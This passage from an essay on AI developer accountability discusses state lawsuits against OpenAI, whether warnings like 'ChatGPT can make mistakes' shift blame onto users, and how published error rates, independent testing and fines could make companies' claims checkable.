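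A specific promise is easier to use as evidence than a general one. The states accuse OpenAI of failing to keep a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. A court could settle this by comparing the pledge with OpenAI's records. The phrase "trustworthy and reliable" is harder to disprove, because OpenAI could say it means reliable for most purposes. American courts also often treat vague praise of a product as ordinary sales talk. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" also helps OpenAI, because no mistake could prove it false.

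### Will lawsuits make companies say less?

If plaintiffs can use a company's admissions against it, its lawyers will want it to admit less. Wan and colleagues suspected this was why they found so few published risk tests.

But companies can also face lawsuits for keeping quiet. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of "concealing serious risks" and suppressing internal warnings. The first page of the office's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page for parents, and the complaint's opening paragraph is just "Not so." A company that had told parents about the failures its staff had found would be less exposed to a charge of concealment.

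How lawsuits affect candor therefore depends on what courts punish. If they punish a company for telling people something different from what it knew, it can protect itself by publishing its test results or making more modest claims. If they treat any documented fault as proof of wrongdoing, a company is safer not looking for faults. The Georgia judge was right to refuse to treat OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes as negligence.

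Politics may also affect which companies face suits. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Texas also sued OpenAI in October. OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was backing the Senate campaign of the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The absence of a lawsuit is therefore poor evidence that a company's claims are accurate, though the allegations in the suits may still be true.

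### Do warnings shift the blame to users?

A notice telling users to check important information also implies that checking is their responsibility. Critics can reasonably worry that a developer will release an unreliable product with a one-line warning and then blame users for later accidents. Professional users already bear much of this responsibility. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have penalized lawyers for filing AI-written documents with invented citations, treating these as failures to check rather than excusable errors by the tool.

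Expecting users to check a model's answers is fair for a lawyer, who has a duty to the court and can look up a case in minutes. It is less fair for someone who asks the model whether two medicines are safe together because she has no pharmacist to ask. A useful test from law and economics is to assign responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about drug doses, 10,000 of them wrong, and each takes two minutes to check. If users followed a general warning to check every answer, it would take them about 33,000 hours, or 200 minutes per error. If the developer's tests flagged 50,000 answers as risky, including 6,000 of the wrong ones, users could check only those, at about 17 minutes per error. The developer can sort the answers once for all users, few of whom would do it themselves if given only a general warning.

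The case for keeping warnings is that removing them wouldn't shift any of the burden of mistakes to the developer. Nobody knows how to build a chatbot that makes no mistakes, and a new user who gets no warning is worse informed. Some users check more when an answer is worded as uncertain. A developer that drops its warnings could also claim that its product no longer needs them.

Courts could keep the benefit and limit the blame-shifting by giving a warning legal weight only to the extent that the user could act on it. They would ask whether the warning identified the kind of answer that turned out to be wrong, whether the user had a practical way to check the answer, and whether the company's advertising had discouraged her from checking. Under this approach, OpenAI would probably still have won against Walters, because Riehl had specific reasons to doubt the summary and was able to check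 it. Air Canada would still have lost, because Moffatt could have reached the correct page with one click but had been given no reason to open it.

This approach might lead companies to warn about everything in detail, as drug manufacturers do in leaflets that few patients finish. To discourage this, a court would have to treat a list of 200 possible faults as no better than a general notice, unless the relevant fault appeared where the user would see it.

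### What accountability requires

Using a disclosure to hold a developer to account requires three things. The developer must make a claim specific enough to compare with its conduct or with other companies' claims. Someone independent must have enough access to check the claim. And the developer must lose something if the claim proves false.

These conditions work together. Suppose a misleading safety claim would bring a company an extra $5 million in sales. A maximum fine of $1 million wouldn't deter the company even if discovery were certain. A $15 million fine would, but only if the chance of paying it were above one in three. If the chance were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. Better access raises the chance of discovery, and so do comparable claims, because a false figure stands out more when several companies report the same measure.

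The main strength of courts is that they can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify, whereas METR's reviewers depended on what Anthropic agreed to give them. Attorneys general can also demand information before they sue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of states had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics and that the company was cooperating. The consequences of a lawsuit can be severe. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and add safety measures to settle claims from nearly every state over harm to children. But lawsuits come after the harm and take years, and many end in settlements that leave open whether the company's statements were false.

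Regulators can act sooner, but each of the rules now in force has gaps. The European Commission has access to information from developers and can impose large fines, but much of that information stays confidential, so customers can't use it to compare chatbots. Under SB 53, developers must publish their claims, but those claims are about catastrophes and the maximum fine is small. The AGCM can punish DeepSeek and Mistral for removing a banner, but it can't punish them if the banner doesn't help anyone.

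Most developers publish no error rate for everyday tasks that an outsider could compare with a competitor's, so a regulator has little to check or punish. A law could require each large developer to publish such rates for a few tasks, using questions that an independent body keeps secret and replaces regularly. The same body could rerun the tests after release without access to the company's internal systems. To check results from tests before release or from real conversations, it would need the power to inspect the developer's records. If the fine for a false figure rose with revenue, as it does in the EU, even the largest companies would have reason to get the figures right.
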